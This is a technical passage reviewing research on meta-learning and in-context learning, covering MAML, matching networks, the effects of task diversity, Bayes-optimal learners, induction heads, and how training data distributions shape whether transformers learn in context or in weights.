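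Their simplest experiment used sine waves of random height and phase. A network trained in the usual way on all the waves at once received contradictory answers for the same input and could not adapt to a new wave from a handful of points. A network trained with MAML could adapt from five points, and even when they all lay in one half of the range, it could also predict the wave in the other half. It had learned the equivalent of an overhypothesis, that every curve in this family is a sine wave, so it needed the new points only to work out the height and phase.

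On Omniglot with 20 categories and one example of each, MAML reached 95.8% accuracy and the matching network 93.8%, although the two studies split the characters differently. With five categories and no convolutional layers in either model, MAML reached 89.7% and Santoro's network 82.8%. These scores come from an easy version of the test, which draws categories from the whole collection. The original test, as *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) describes it, draws them from a single alphabet, whose characters tend to look alike.

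### Why the labels must change

Step 1 of the algorithm numbers the characters at random in each episode. If a particular character were number 3 in every episode that contained it, the network could store that number in its weights and ignore the examples. Its training loss would fall, but it would be unable to classify a new character. Santoro's team and Ritter's team both reshuffled the labels for this reason.

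Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, trained MAML on 20-way one-shot tasks in which each Omniglot training character kept the same number from 1 to 20 in every task, so that each number stood for 60 different characters. MAML scored 99.2% on the training tasks before taking an inner step, that is, before using any of a task's examples. On new characters it scored 7.8%, where guessing gives 5%.

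Matching networks could fail in the same way, even though they always compute their answers from the examples. If every episode contains exactly one character for each number, a network can solve it by giving similar descriptions to all 60 characters numbered 3. Reshuffling removes this shortcut, because two of those characters can now appear in the same episode and need different answers.

Training on reshuffled labels makes it useless to memorise particular categories, so the network has to learn a procedure. Memorising was equally useless to the monkeys in Medin's review that trained on four objects in every possible pairing. But the word "cup" means the same thing every day, and a child who did not store its meaning in long-term memory would be at a disadvantage. Training on reshuffled labels is therefore a poor imitation of how children learn words.

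Not every problem allows reshuffling. Yin and colleagues give the example of judging how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. Each object has its own standard position, which can be worked out from the labelled examples. But a network trained on only 50 objects can memorise all 50 positions. Scrambling the angles is not a solution, because it would leave nothing to learn.

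Their remedy adds random noise to the weights that the inner loop does not change, and adds a loss penalty for making them precise. Memorising the position of every object requires more weights to be precise than reading it off the examples does, so the penalty favours using the examples. For one type of network, the mean squared error on new objects was 8.5 with no penalty, 6.9 with an ordinary weight penalty like Feinman and Lake's, and 2.9 with this one. On Omniglot with permanent numbers, the penalty raised MAML's score on new characters from 7.8% to 83.3%.

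### The best possible answer

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that if training succeeded completely, the network would make the same predictions as a Bayesian model whose prior is the task distribution, even though the training does not explicitly use Bayes' rule.

In their example, each episode uses a new coin whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the network predicts each toss from the earlier ones. In every episode that begins with a head, the network makes the same prediction for the second toss, because its input is the same even though the coins differ. Coins that favour heads are more common among these episodes, and the second toss is also a head in two thirds of the episodes. Predicting heads with probability 2/3 gives the lowest average loss, 0.64, compared with 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.84 for 0.9. By the same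 reasoning, the best prediction after $n$ heads in $t$ tosses is $(n+1)/(t+2)$.

In general, if $T$ is the unknown task, the minimum of the loss is

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid S, x)\, P(y \mid x, T).$$

The best prediction averages the answers from every possible task, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples better. The marble model does this when it predicts the next marble from a new bag. In the hierarchical model, a modeller writes down the form of the prior and works out the consequences, while in meta-learning the network learns the prior only from its training tasks. If every coin in training had two heads or two tails, the best prediction after one head would be another head with probability 1. An experimenter can therefore encourage a particular inductive bias by choosing training tasks for which that bias is correct.

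Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses and examined its memory. Optimal prediction depends only on the numbers of heads and tails so far, not their order. The network's memory states formed a grid much like a chart of those two numbers.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran a broader check in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks simple enough to have an exact Bayesian solution. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next value in a sequence. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, the networks behaved almost identically to the exact solutions. For each task, ten networks with different starting weights converged on the same behaviour, and networks trained on 20-step episodes still did well on 30-step ones.

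Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks did the same computation internally as the Bayesian solution, by trying to translate the memory states of each into those of the other. Translating from network to Bayesian solution worked well, but the reverse did not always work, probably because the networks stored more information than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads call for the same predictions, but a network may store them as different states because the loss does not reward merging them.

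### What stops a real network from reaching it

Mikulik and colleagues state that their result requires some setting of the weights to produce the optimal behaviour, and training to find that setting. Both conditions are plausible for tasks with coins and slot machines. Harder tasks usually have no exact solution to compare with, so nobody can say how close a network is to optimal.

In Santoro's table, the LSTM fails the first condition, or at least training could not get it there. It was trained on the same episodes as the network with separate memory, but its accuracy levelled off at about 63% because it cannot easily keep drawings and numbers apart in its activations. Ortega and colleagues add that a network's behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well it happens to generalise, which the theory does not guarantee.

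The failure with permanent labels has a different cause. With permanent labels, $P(y \mid x, T)$ in the formula above is the same for every training task that contains the character $x$, so the examples drop out of the sum and ignoring them is optimal. In their experiment with rotated objects, Yin and colleagues found that networks which memorised had a lower training loss than networks which used the examples, so better optimisation would have made the problem worse. Training optimises a network only for its training tasks, which are a sample of the tasks its designers care about.

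Even a perfect Bayesian learner would differ from people. It considers only the average outcome, so it is indifferent to risk, and it treats unknown odds like known ones, while people dislike such ambiguity. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that produced agents sensitive to both risk and ambiguity. A researcher who uses a meta-trained network to model human learning has to decide which of these behaviours the training should produce.

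### How much comes from good features

The strength of these results depends on the baseline. Vinyals and colleagues included a network trained by ordinary classification on the same training categories, without episodes, and used its last hidden layer to find the example most similar to each query. The table gives one-shot accuracy on new categories, with five categories per episode except where marked.

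| Test | Raw pixels | Features from classification | Matching network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 41.7% | 80.0% | 98.1% |
| Omniglot, 20 categories | 26.7% | 69.5% | 93.8% |
| miniImageNet | 23.0% | 36.6% | 44.2% |
| ImageNet, random categories | 42.0% | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet, dogs | 41.4% | 59.8% | 58.8% |

Training by ordinary classification accounts for about two thirds of the matching network's advantage over raw pixels on five-way Omniglot and miniImageNet, and for almost nine tenths of it on the random ImageNet categories. In the last row, Vinyals and colleagues tested on all 118 breeds of dog after removing them from training, and training on episodes did not help. They suspect this was because the training episodes mixed random categories, which usually differ a great deal, while the test required distinguishing similar ones. On the Bayesian reading, the network had learned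 the wrong prior for telling similar categories apart.

How researchers use the features also matters. Finn and colleagues report two baselines for one-shot miniImageNet. Fine-tuning a trained network's weights on the new examples scores 28.9%, while classifying by the nearest example scores 41.1%, close to the 43.6% of a matching network on the same split. A study that reported only the fine-tuning baseline would have greatly exaggerated the benefit of meta-learning.

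Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, compared methods under the same conditions and found that their results differed less as the networks got deeper. An ordinary classifier with a new last layer was competitive with meta-learning, and did better when the new categories came from a different kind of picture than the training categories. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, trained one network to classify all the training categories at once, then fitted a simple classifier to its features for each new task. This approach beat the best meta-learning methods of the time.

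In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2020) let MAML's inner loop change only the last layer and kept all the other weights where the outer loop had left them. Accuracy on the standard image tests hardly fell, so the inner loop was apparently doing little more than matching existing features to the five labels. Finn and colleagues had allowed for this, describing MAML as building a representation so widely useful that slight changes, mainly to the last layer, are enough to learn a new task.

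Most of the gain on these tests therefore comes from features that old and new categories share, which a network can learn from ordinary classification or from episodes. Feinman and Lake's networks acquired a shape bias in the same way. Training on episodes still helps where classification produces poor features, as on Omniglot. A matching network trained on Omniglot also did somewhat better than the classifier's features on a separate dataset, of handwritten digits (72% against 63% with ten categories).

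The objection is limited because image tests are a special case. Whether two pictures show the same animal does not depend on the episode, so one set of features works for every episode. With sine waves, coins and Harlow's pairs of objects, the same input needs different answers in different episodes, so fixed features are not enough and the learner has to use the examples. Huisman, Moerland and colleagues (2023) returned to Hochreiter's design in *Are LSTMs good few-shot learners?* and found that a plain LSTM did better than MAML on sine waves but worse on images.

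## How many training tasks, and how varied

Whether a network trains by ordinary classification or on episodes, what it carries over to new image categories is mostly a set of features. It learns these features from its training tasks, so the number and variety of tasks should affect how well the features work on new ones. Theory explains fairly clearly why many tasks help. The experiments are harder to interpret, partly because researchers have measured "diversity" in different ways.

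### Splitting the cost of good features

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analysed a network that learns many tasks at once. Suppose the tasks are to recognise faces, so that "Is this Mary?" is one task and "Is this John?" is another. The lower layers turn each picture into a short list of features, which all the tasks share. Each task also has its own few output weights, which combine the features into a yes or a no. Baxter proved that the number of labelled examples needed for each task is roughly

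$$m \approx a + \frac{b}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ is the cost of learning one task with the right features, and $b$ is the cost of finding those features. Examples of Mary do nothing to set John's output weights, so every task has to pay $a$ in full. But examples from every task help to set the features, so the tasks split $b$ between them.

Suppose $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 1,000.

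| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in all | Examples in all if the tasks shared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 | 1,010,000 |

Going from one task to 100 reduces the number of examples needed per task by 990, and going from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by only nine more. Once the network has good features, learning a new face takes about 10 examples instead of 1,010.

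In the theorem, $a$ grows with the number of features and $b$ with the number of weights that compute them. Feinman and Lake's small network had 30 features and 1,830 such weights (counting the adjustable constants), so most of the pictures would be needed to learn the features. This is typical, because someone who doesn't know the right features in advance needs a large network to be sure that it can compute them. The formula leaves out constant factors that depend on the accuracy required, so it describes how the number of pictures needed per task falls as tasks are added but cannot predict the actual number. If the features are already right, $b$ is zero and learning a thousand tasks together takes as many pictures per task as learning one.

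The single-task row of the table has the smallest total, but features learned from one task may suit only that task. A network trained only to pick out Mary might rely on her glasses. For new tasks, Baxter therefore also requires the number of training tasks to be at least proportional to the number of weights in the feature layers. That many tasks are enough, but Baxter could not prove that they are necessary, and in practice far fewer seem to work. In one of Baxter's experiments, features with several hundred thousand weights, learned from 400 Japanese characters, worked well for about 2,600 others.

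The marble model also learned best from many categories with only two examples of each. In Baxter's result, by contrast, the number of examples per task never falls below $a$, no matter how many tasks there are.

### What "related" means

Baxter's result holds only when the tasks are related in two ways. The training tasks and the new tasks must come from the same source, which Baxter calls an environment and treats as a probability distribution over tasks. One set of features must also work well for most tasks from that source.

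Tasks can share useful features even when their answers differ. "Is this Mary?" and "Is this John?" have opposite answers for any picture of Mary, but features unaffected by lighting help with both. If half the tasks were recognising faces and the other half predicting share prices, the network would need a separate list of features for each kind of task, and only half the tasks would help it learn each list.

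The guarantee for new tasks also covers only the average error. If the average error across the environment is 5%, then at most one task in ten can have an error of 50% or more, but we cannot tell from the theorem which tasks those are. The theorem offers no guarantee for tasks from outside that environment, which may be why training on episodes did not help the matching network of Vinyals and colleagues with dog breeds.

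### A thousand tasks that teach one thing

Baxter's training tasks are a random sample from the environment. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, instead require the training tasks to be diverse, in the sense that together they reveal everything about the features that a new task may need. Under this condition, the total number of examples for $t$ training tasks grows as

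$$C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F}),$$

where $C(\mathcal{H})$ measures the complexity of the possible feature layers and $C(\mathcal{F})$ that of the possible output layers. Dividing by $t$ gives Baxter's $a + b/n$ again. A new task then costs only $C(\mathcal{F})$.

Training on many tasks isn't enough if they all depend on the same feature. Suppose a network receives a hundred measurements of a parcel, which together determine its weight and volume, and each task is to predict what one delivery company charges. The network trains on a thousand companies that all charge by weight, at different rates. It learns to compute weight and predicts every price perfectly, so training doesn't lead it to compute volume. If the next company charges by volume, the network can't learn to predict its prices accurately, however many it sees, unless it changes its features. Training on two companies, one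 charging by weight and one by volume, would have prepared it better than training on the thousand.

There are also cases in between. Suppose weight and volume vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Half of the companies charge the weight plus a tenth of the volume, and the other half charge the weight minus a tenth of the volume. A network that ignores volume then has a mean squared error of only 0.01 on the training tasks, but its error is 1 for a company that charges purely by volume. The theory describes this with a number $\nu$, such that, roughly,

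$$\text{error on the new task} \le \frac{\text{error on the training tasks}}{\nu} + \varepsilon,$$

where both errors are those that come from imperfect features and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance. Here $\nu$ is 0.01, so training has to make the features a hundred times more accurate than the new task requires. With the thousand companies that charged only by weight, $\nu$ is zero and the bound is useless.

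*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies a similar condition to in-context learning. A network trained on unlimited examples of only a few tasks can do perfectly in training and still gain little on a new task. In the paper's experiments, a fairly small number of training tasks could be enough for transfer, which worked better the closer the new task was to them. A network trained on too few tasks can also memorise the answers, as happened with the 50 rotated objects of Yin and colleagues. Some sequence models begin to use their examples only when the training data are varied enough.

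Full coverage is not always desirable, though. A shape bias is a kind of gap in coverage. Feinman and Lake's networks trained on names that went by shape, and they came to favour shape and treat colour much as the parcel network treats volume. This helps when the next name goes by shape but hurts when it goes by colour. Training tasks that vary in every possible way would remove the bias that makes learning from one example possible, so the best training tasks cover what the new tasks will need and little else.

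### Repeating the same few tasks

Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, tested the common belief that more varied training tasks make better learners. They trained six meta-learning methods, including MAML and matching networks, and changed only how a program chose the training tasks. The test was the same each time, with 1,024 tasks made from new categories. Most of the experiments used five categories per task and one example of each.

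Kumar and colleagues measured diversity using a trained network's description of each category, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrows for several categories span a box, and the diversity is the square of the box's volume. For two arrows of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, this is $\sin^2\theta$, which is 1 at right angles, 0.25 at 30 degrees and zero if they point the same way. They applied the calculation to the categories in a task, then to the tasks in a batch (the group of tasks used for one change to the weights), and then to the batches. They scaled the result so that choosing categories at random, the usual method, scores 1.

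The table shows four of the paper's eight ways of choosing tasks. Repeating a task means keeping the same five categories but sampling new pictures of them and reshuffling the labels.

| Training tasks | Diversity | MAML, Omniglot | MAML, miniImageNet | Matching network, Omniglot | Matching network, miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 98.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% | 43.8% |
| One task, repeated throughout | 0 | 85.5% | 36.7% | 64.4% | 35.1% |
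| One batch of tasks, repeated throughout | 0 | 97.2% | 48.8% | 76.1% | 42.2% |
| Categories chosen to be as different as possible | 12.86 | 97.6% | 48.1% | 92.3% | 42.7% |

Training on a single task lowered accuracy sharply, though MAML trained on just five characters still classified new ones correctly 85% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Repeating one batch usually lowered accuracy only slightly, with the matching network on Omniglot as the main exception. Extra diversity rarely improved accuracy and often reduced it slightly. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a tiny fragment of the data can be enough, and that current methods fail to benefit from the rest.

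On miniImageNet, however, the repeated batch contained about 59 of the 64 training categories. It held 32 tasks of five categories each, so the chance that a given category appeared in none of them is $(59/64)^{32}$, or about 7%. Omniglot is the better test, because the repeated batch could contain at most 160 of more than a thousand training characters. MAML lost only about one percentage point there, which fits Baxter's experience with Japanese characters.

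The measure of diversity is also questionable. In another condition, each batch consisted of repeats of a single task, with a new task chosen at random for each batch. This scored almost zero for diversity, although the network met a different task at every step of training. MAML reached 97.8% on Omniglot and 48.2% on miniImageNet this way, close to its results with random tasks. The score depends heavily on variety within a batch, whereas the theory concerns variety over all of training.

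Repetition lowered accuracy more when the new categories came from a different kind of picture. Kumar and colleagues also trained the six methods on a mixture of image collections and tested them on traffic signs, which were not in the mixture. Repeating one batch lowered the accuracy of the two best methods from 53% to 40% and from 49% to 42%. The other four changed less, but their accuracy was lower to begin with.

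### Variety or similarity

If the best training tasks cover what new tasks require, more variety should help in some cases and hurt in others. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, found both effects with one training set. Their networks classified five-second recordings of ground motion as containing a seismic signal or only noise. They simulated the signals using five settings, such as the shape of the source and the number of rock layers, each at three levels, which gave $3^5 = 243$ tasks of 420 recordings each. They embedded the signals in real noise five times as powerful.

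To measure how similar two tasks were, Myren and colleagues trained a separate network on each, fed the same recordings to both networks and compared the activations. The more similar two tasks were by this measure, the better a network trained on one usually did on the other. They then grouped the tasks into a tree by similarity, set aside one main branch of 102 tasks for testing and trained on tasks from the rest. They also tested the networks on 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings.

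One training scheme used every task equally often. The other favoured diversity by giving each task a weight of $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of forks between the root of the tree and the task. A lone task two forks from the root gets a weight of 1/4, the same as the total for a cluster of eight similar tasks that are each five forks from the root ($8 \times 1/32$). Both schemes used the same pool of tasks, so diversity here meant giving unusual tasks more weight.

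The diverse scheme did worse than equal sampling on the simulated test tasks, which were unlike the tasks it had shifted training towards, and better on the real earthquakes, which were more like them. Because the same change in variety had opposite effects, this is strong evidence against variety helping by itself. The evidence that similarity is the cause is weaker, since it rests on two sampling schemes and two test sets. Similarity was also an imperfect guide to difficulty, as the networks adapted to the real recordings more slowly than the similarity scores would suggest. Myren and colleagues did not vary the number of tasks.

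### When learning never stops

Most of these experiments test a network once, after its training has ended, but a child goes on learning while the mixture of things to learn keeps changing. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied networks that keep learning as their tasks change. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error, from rewards. Their network controlled an agent that moved around a small grid, fetching objects and combining them in the right order to make a goal object. The agent could see the grid and knew the goal, but it had to work out the recipe.

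The researchers varied diversity by changing the number of different floor plans, ways of assigning objects to a recipe, or recipe structures. They trained the agent on one set of tasks and then switched it to a new set, without resetting its weights. The more varied the first set, the less the agent's success rate dropped at the switch. In a second environment, where the agent moved freely instead of from square to square, the drop shrank from about 95 percentage points to about 50 as the number of object assignments rose from one to 1,000.

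The researchers then put the agent through ten sets of tasks in a row, each with $n$ recipes and $n$ floor plans. With $n = 16$, the agent kept improving, from 69% success at the end of the first set to 94% at the end of the tenth. With $n = 256$, it started each new set about as well as it had finished the last one but hardly improved, reaching 79% on the third set and 81% on the tenth. Final success fell with each doubling of $n$ above 16. Yet the agent with $n = 256$ kept improving at old tasks it no longer practised, and its success on the first set rose from 77% when it moved on to 93% after the tenth.

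Seth and colleagues suggest that the agent kept refining what all the sets had in common and neglected what was specific to the current one. Larger networks, a transformer and three methods designed for continual learning did not remove the plateau. The same pattern appeared in a physics game with randomly generated levels.

The amount of practice per task may be part of the explanation. Training lasted 100 million steps for every value of $n$. With $n = 16$ there are 256 combinations of recipe and floor plan, so the agent gets about 390,000 steps on each. With $n = 256$ there are 65,536 combinations and only about 1,500 steps for each, and a single attempt can take up to 256 steps. With so little practice on any one combination, the agent has little chance to learn what is special about it. The experiment therefore shows the drawback of variety when the total amount of training is fixed,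 and longer training might reduce it.

### Which concepts the tasks use

The kind of task may also matter if the aim is a network that generalises as people do. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, started with four networks already trained to describe images. They trained a small transformer on top of each to pick up new concepts from examples. In each episode, the transformer saw 120 images, guessed whether each one fitted a hidden concept, such as fabric items or small animals, and was told the answer after each guess. Training also adjusted a single layer that transformed the original descriptions of the images.

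The researchers tested whether that layer's descriptions matched human judgements better than the original ones. Their largest test used 4.7 million choices in which people had picked the odd one out of three pictures. The adjusted descriptions predicted these choices better for all four networks, although training had used no data from people.

The control was a layer of the same kind, trained on the same concepts but with a separate output for each, so the network never had to infer which concept applied. This is essentially Baxter's arrangement of shared features and separate output weights. The control predicted human behaviour less well in most comparisons, so the gain did not come from exposure to many concepts alone.

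Demircan and colleagues then changed the source of the tasks. The original concepts came from a program that breaks down a network's activations into separate, mostly recognisable concepts. One alternative based each task on a raw activation, which usually mixes several concepts. The other used concepts from an earlier layer, mostly textures, patterns and parts of objects. Both alternatives generally matched human behaviour less well. But training on episodes with any of these kinds of task improved the match to brain scans from three people, and no kind was consistently best.

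The three sources also supplied different numbers of training tasks, with 7,251 built from the recognisable high-level concepts, 768 from raw activations and 499 from the earlier layer. The first source's advantage could therefore come partly from having about nine times as many tasks as the second and over fourteen times as many as the third. Demircan and colleagues leave the effect of task diversity to future work, and a simple first step would be to repeat the comparison with 499 tasks from each source.

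## When sequence prediction alone produces learning to learn

Training on episodes forces a network to use the examples in each episode, because the labels change from one episode to the next. Ordinary text doesn't force a language model to do this, because words mostly keep their meanings and the model only has to predict the next one. Yet in 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, a large language model trained this way, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input.

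A network can make some predictions in two ways. Suppose a news story introduces an engineer called Vesna Tarbuk. When "Vesna" comes up again, the next word is probably "Tarbuk". If the name appeared often in training, the network could have stored the pairing in its weights. This is in-weights learning, the gradual storage of information about particular words or categories. Even if the name never appeared in training, the network can find the earlier "Vesna" in the story and copy the word after it, which is in-context learning. For a famous name both methods give the right answer, so the training loss alone does not determine which one a network will learn.

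### Finding a match and copying its label

A transformer is a network that reads a sequence of items and can compare each item with all the earlier ones. It represents every item by a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to the list. The comparison is called attention. From the list at position $i$ the network computes two others, a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$ (this "query" is unrelated to the queries in an episode). Position $i$ then gives every position $j$ up to its own the weight

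$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{k_j \cdot q_i}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{k_m \cdot q_i}}$$

and adds to its own list a weighted average of information from those positions. The matching networks of Vinyals and colleagues use nearly the same rule, but they receive each example with its label already attached. In a sequence, the picture and its label are separate items, as in "arch, dax, cube, fep, arch, ?". If the last arch looks for items like itself, it finds the first arch and not the label that came after it.

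Two layers of attention can solve this with a circuit called an induction head. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, breaks it into four steps:

1. In the first layer, each label attends to the item just before it, using position alone.
2. The label copies a description of that item into a spare part of its own list, so "dax" now also carries "comes after an arch".
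3. In the second layer, the last arch looks for a label that carries "comes after an arch", and finds "dax".
4. It copies "dax" into its own list, and the network outputs that label.

Nothing in these steps depends on what an arch or a dax is, so the circuit works for pairs that never occurred in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) links these circuits to a sudden change early in training. Models acquired most of their in-context learning ability during this change, while induction heads were forming. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the change came at a different point, the induction heads and the in-context learning shifted with it. Of the small attention-only models, only the one-layer model never went through the change.

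Reddy's analysis explains why the change is sudden. Take a sequence of eight items with their labels, followed by a ninth item to classify, 17 positions in all. In a simplified version of the circuit, the last item gives the correct label the weight

$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+16}, \qquad y = s_2\,\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+8},$$

where $s_1$ is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous item and $s_2$ is how strongly the second layer looks for a match. With both at zero the weight is 6%. Raising only $s_1$ to 5 leaves it at 6%, and raising only $s_2$ to 5 brings it to 10%. With both at 5 it is 88%. Each step is nearly useless without the other, so gradient descent gets little reward for improving either until both have begun to form.

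Something else has to start the process. In Reddy's experiments, each sequence contained eight of 32 possible labels. The networks first slowly learned to guess one of the labels in the sequence, which raised their accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8, and the jump came after that. When Reddy used only eight labels, all present in every sequence, this guessing no longer helped, and only two of six networks learned the in-context solution.

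### Which training data favour using the examples

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked which properties of ordinary text encourage a network to use its context. They built artificial sequences from Omniglot's handwritten characters so that they could change one property at a time. Each sequence had eight pictures, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture whose label a 12-layer transformer had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. This arrangement made MAML memorise in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, so one might expect memorisation here too.

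The property that mattered most was clustered repetition, which Chan and colleagues call burstiness. Once a rare word has appeared in a text, it is far more likely than usual to appear there again. To imitate this, Chan and colleagues made some sequences in which the final picture's character had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, they drew the characters at random. With 1,600 characters, the final one then appears among the eight examples in only about one sequence in 200, so the network needs to have stored its label.

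After training, they gave the networks two tests:

- The in-context test used two characters that were not in the training set, with four drawings of each. For every sequence the researchers labelled one character 0 and the other 1 at random, then asked for the label of another drawing. They compared only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so guessing would score 50%.
- The in-weights test used training characters with their usual labels, but the final character did not appear among the examples. Guessing would usually score 1 in 1,600.

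The first test measures second-order generalisation, although the labels were not new. In training, 0 and 1 had labelled two other characters, so the network also had to override what it had stored about those labels.

As the share of training sequences with clustered repetition rose, the networks did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test. Chan and colleagues then fixed that share at 90% and changed the number of categories. Going from 100 to 1,600 categories improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Each category appears less often when there are more of them, but this does not fully explain the drop in in-weights learning. Even after the same number of exposures to each category, the network trained on 1,600 categories was much slower to learn their labels.

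Rotating and mirroring the Omniglot drawings raised the number of categories to 12,800, and in-context learning improved again. Part of this gain may have a different cause, because some characters, such as a circle, look the same when rotated or mirrored, so the same picture would have more than one label.

A separate experiment showed that having several labels per category also encourages in-context learning. The researchers gave each character a set of possible labels and picked one at random for each sequence, keeping it the same within the sequence. Similarly, a word with several meanings, such as "bank", usually keeps one meaning within a text. When a category has several labels, stored knowledge narrows the answer to those few, and the model needs the context to tell which one applies. The reshuffled labels of meta-learning are the extreme case, in which stored knowledge doesn't help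 in choosing a label.

Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that more variation within categories tended to produce more in-context learning. In the easiest condition, every category was a single unchanging picture. In others they added random noise to the picture, and in the hardest they used all 20 people's drawings of each character. More variation makes it harder to match a new drawing to the examples, but it evidently made storing the labels harder still.

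### Keeping both kinds of learning

In all these experiments the networks were good at one kind of learning or the other. A useful learner needs both, and Chan and colleagues found a distribution that produces them together. Until then every category had been equally common. Now they made the probability of the category with rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the marble model.)

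At $\alpha = 0$ all 12,800 categories are equally common, and the networks learned only in context. At $\alpha = 1$ the most common category makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten about 29%, while the one ranked 1,000th makes up 0.01%. Networks trained on this mixture did well on the in-context test and also learned the labels of the ten most common categories, but never learned the other labels. With a steeper skew, in-context learning disappeared. At $\alpha = 3$ three categories account for 97% of the data, so there is little to gain from learning anything else.

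Word frequencies in natural languages follow this law with an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call this intriguing but warn that the best value could differ under other training conditions. The coexistence was also less complete than the main test suggests. Networks trained at $\alpha = 1$ had both abilities but did not always use the right one. When they could answer with any label they knew, they were less inclined to choose one that appeared in the context.

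Chan and colleagues repeated the training with recurrent networks, including LSTMs, matched as closely as possible in size to the transformers. They tried 15 training settings for each of several designs, and none of the recurrent networks scored above chance on the in-context test. They were no better at in-weights learning either, so they had not simply specialised in it.

An LSTM can learn in context. Santoro and colleagues and Hochreiter and colleagues each trained one that did, on tasks where memorising could not work. When memorising did work, the recurrent networks that Chan and colleagues trained never learned in context, whereas attention makes that solution easy enough to learn.

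Reddy reproduced the main effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers and a classifier, trained on random points instead of drawings. Even a version with two adjustable numbers in its attention layers, $s_1$ and $s_2$, showed them. In Reddy's interpretation, the network learns the in-weights and in-context solutions at the same time, and whichever first brings the loss close to zero leaves almost no error from which the other could learn. More categories and more variation slow down in-weights learning, while clustered repetition speeds up in-context learning. With a Zipf distribution, the network stores the common categories early, and the many rare ones keep the loss high until the induction head forms.

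### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that networks that learn to use their context often stop doing so if training continues. They used the same kind of Omniglot sequences as Chan and colleagues, with clustered repetition in every one, so that using the context was always enough. Chan and colleagues had stopped after 500,000 training steps, while Singh and colleagues continued for up to 50 million. Accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. The training loss fell throughout, so it gave no sign that the ability was disappearing.

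More layers did not prevent the decline, but its speed depended on the make-up of the training data. Singh and colleagues compared two training sets of 256,000 pictures each, one with 12,800 categories of 20 pictures and the other with 1,600 categories of 160 pictures. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly with more categories. A Zipf distribution over categories, with an exponent of 1, delayed the peak and made the decline gentler. In-context learning also declined when they replaced the drawings with word representations from the LLaMA language models.

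The most effective way to keep in-context learning from fading was a penalty on large weights, like the one that helped Feinman and Lake's networks. At moderate strength it worked throughout training, but in-weights learning faded instead, until little or none was left. Apparently the circuit that uses the context needs smaller weights than storing 1,600 labels does. The only way Singh and colleagues found to keep both kinds of learning was to stop training at the right time.

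They suspect that the two circuits compete for space in the lists of numbers that pass between layers. In networks with longer lists, in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly. When they trained networks on sequences that only one of the two methods could solve, longer lists consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. The extra room therefore probably helped in-context learning, when both methods were available, by reducing interference between them. Competition explains why in-context learning might fade, but not why in-weights learning eventually replaces it. They guess that attention always spreads a little weight over the wrong items, so a stored label can reduce the loss slightly more than a copied one.

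Reddy saw no fading, and suggests that larger networks trained on a finite set of pictures may slowly memorise it. Singh and colleagues ran each experiment with only two sets of starting weights, but the same rise and fall has since appeared in quite different tasks.

### Recognising an old task or learning a new one

A network can use its context without learning anything new from it. Suppose a network has trained on draws from two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 50%. It now sees a long series of draws from a new urn, and 60% of them are red. The network could work out which of the two known urns the draws most resemble, settle on the second, and give red a probability of 50%. Or it could estimate the proportion from the draws themselves and give red a probability of about 60%. Only the second method lets the network learn about an urn that was not in the training set.

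Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these the memorising and the generalising predictor. Both are ideal Bayesian learners, but the memorising predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalising predictor's covers every task that could come from the same source. In their version the urns hold eight kinds of ball, and the generalising predictor gives a kind seen $n$ times in $t$ draws the probability $(n+1)/(t+8)$, the coin-tossing formula extended from two outcomes to eight.

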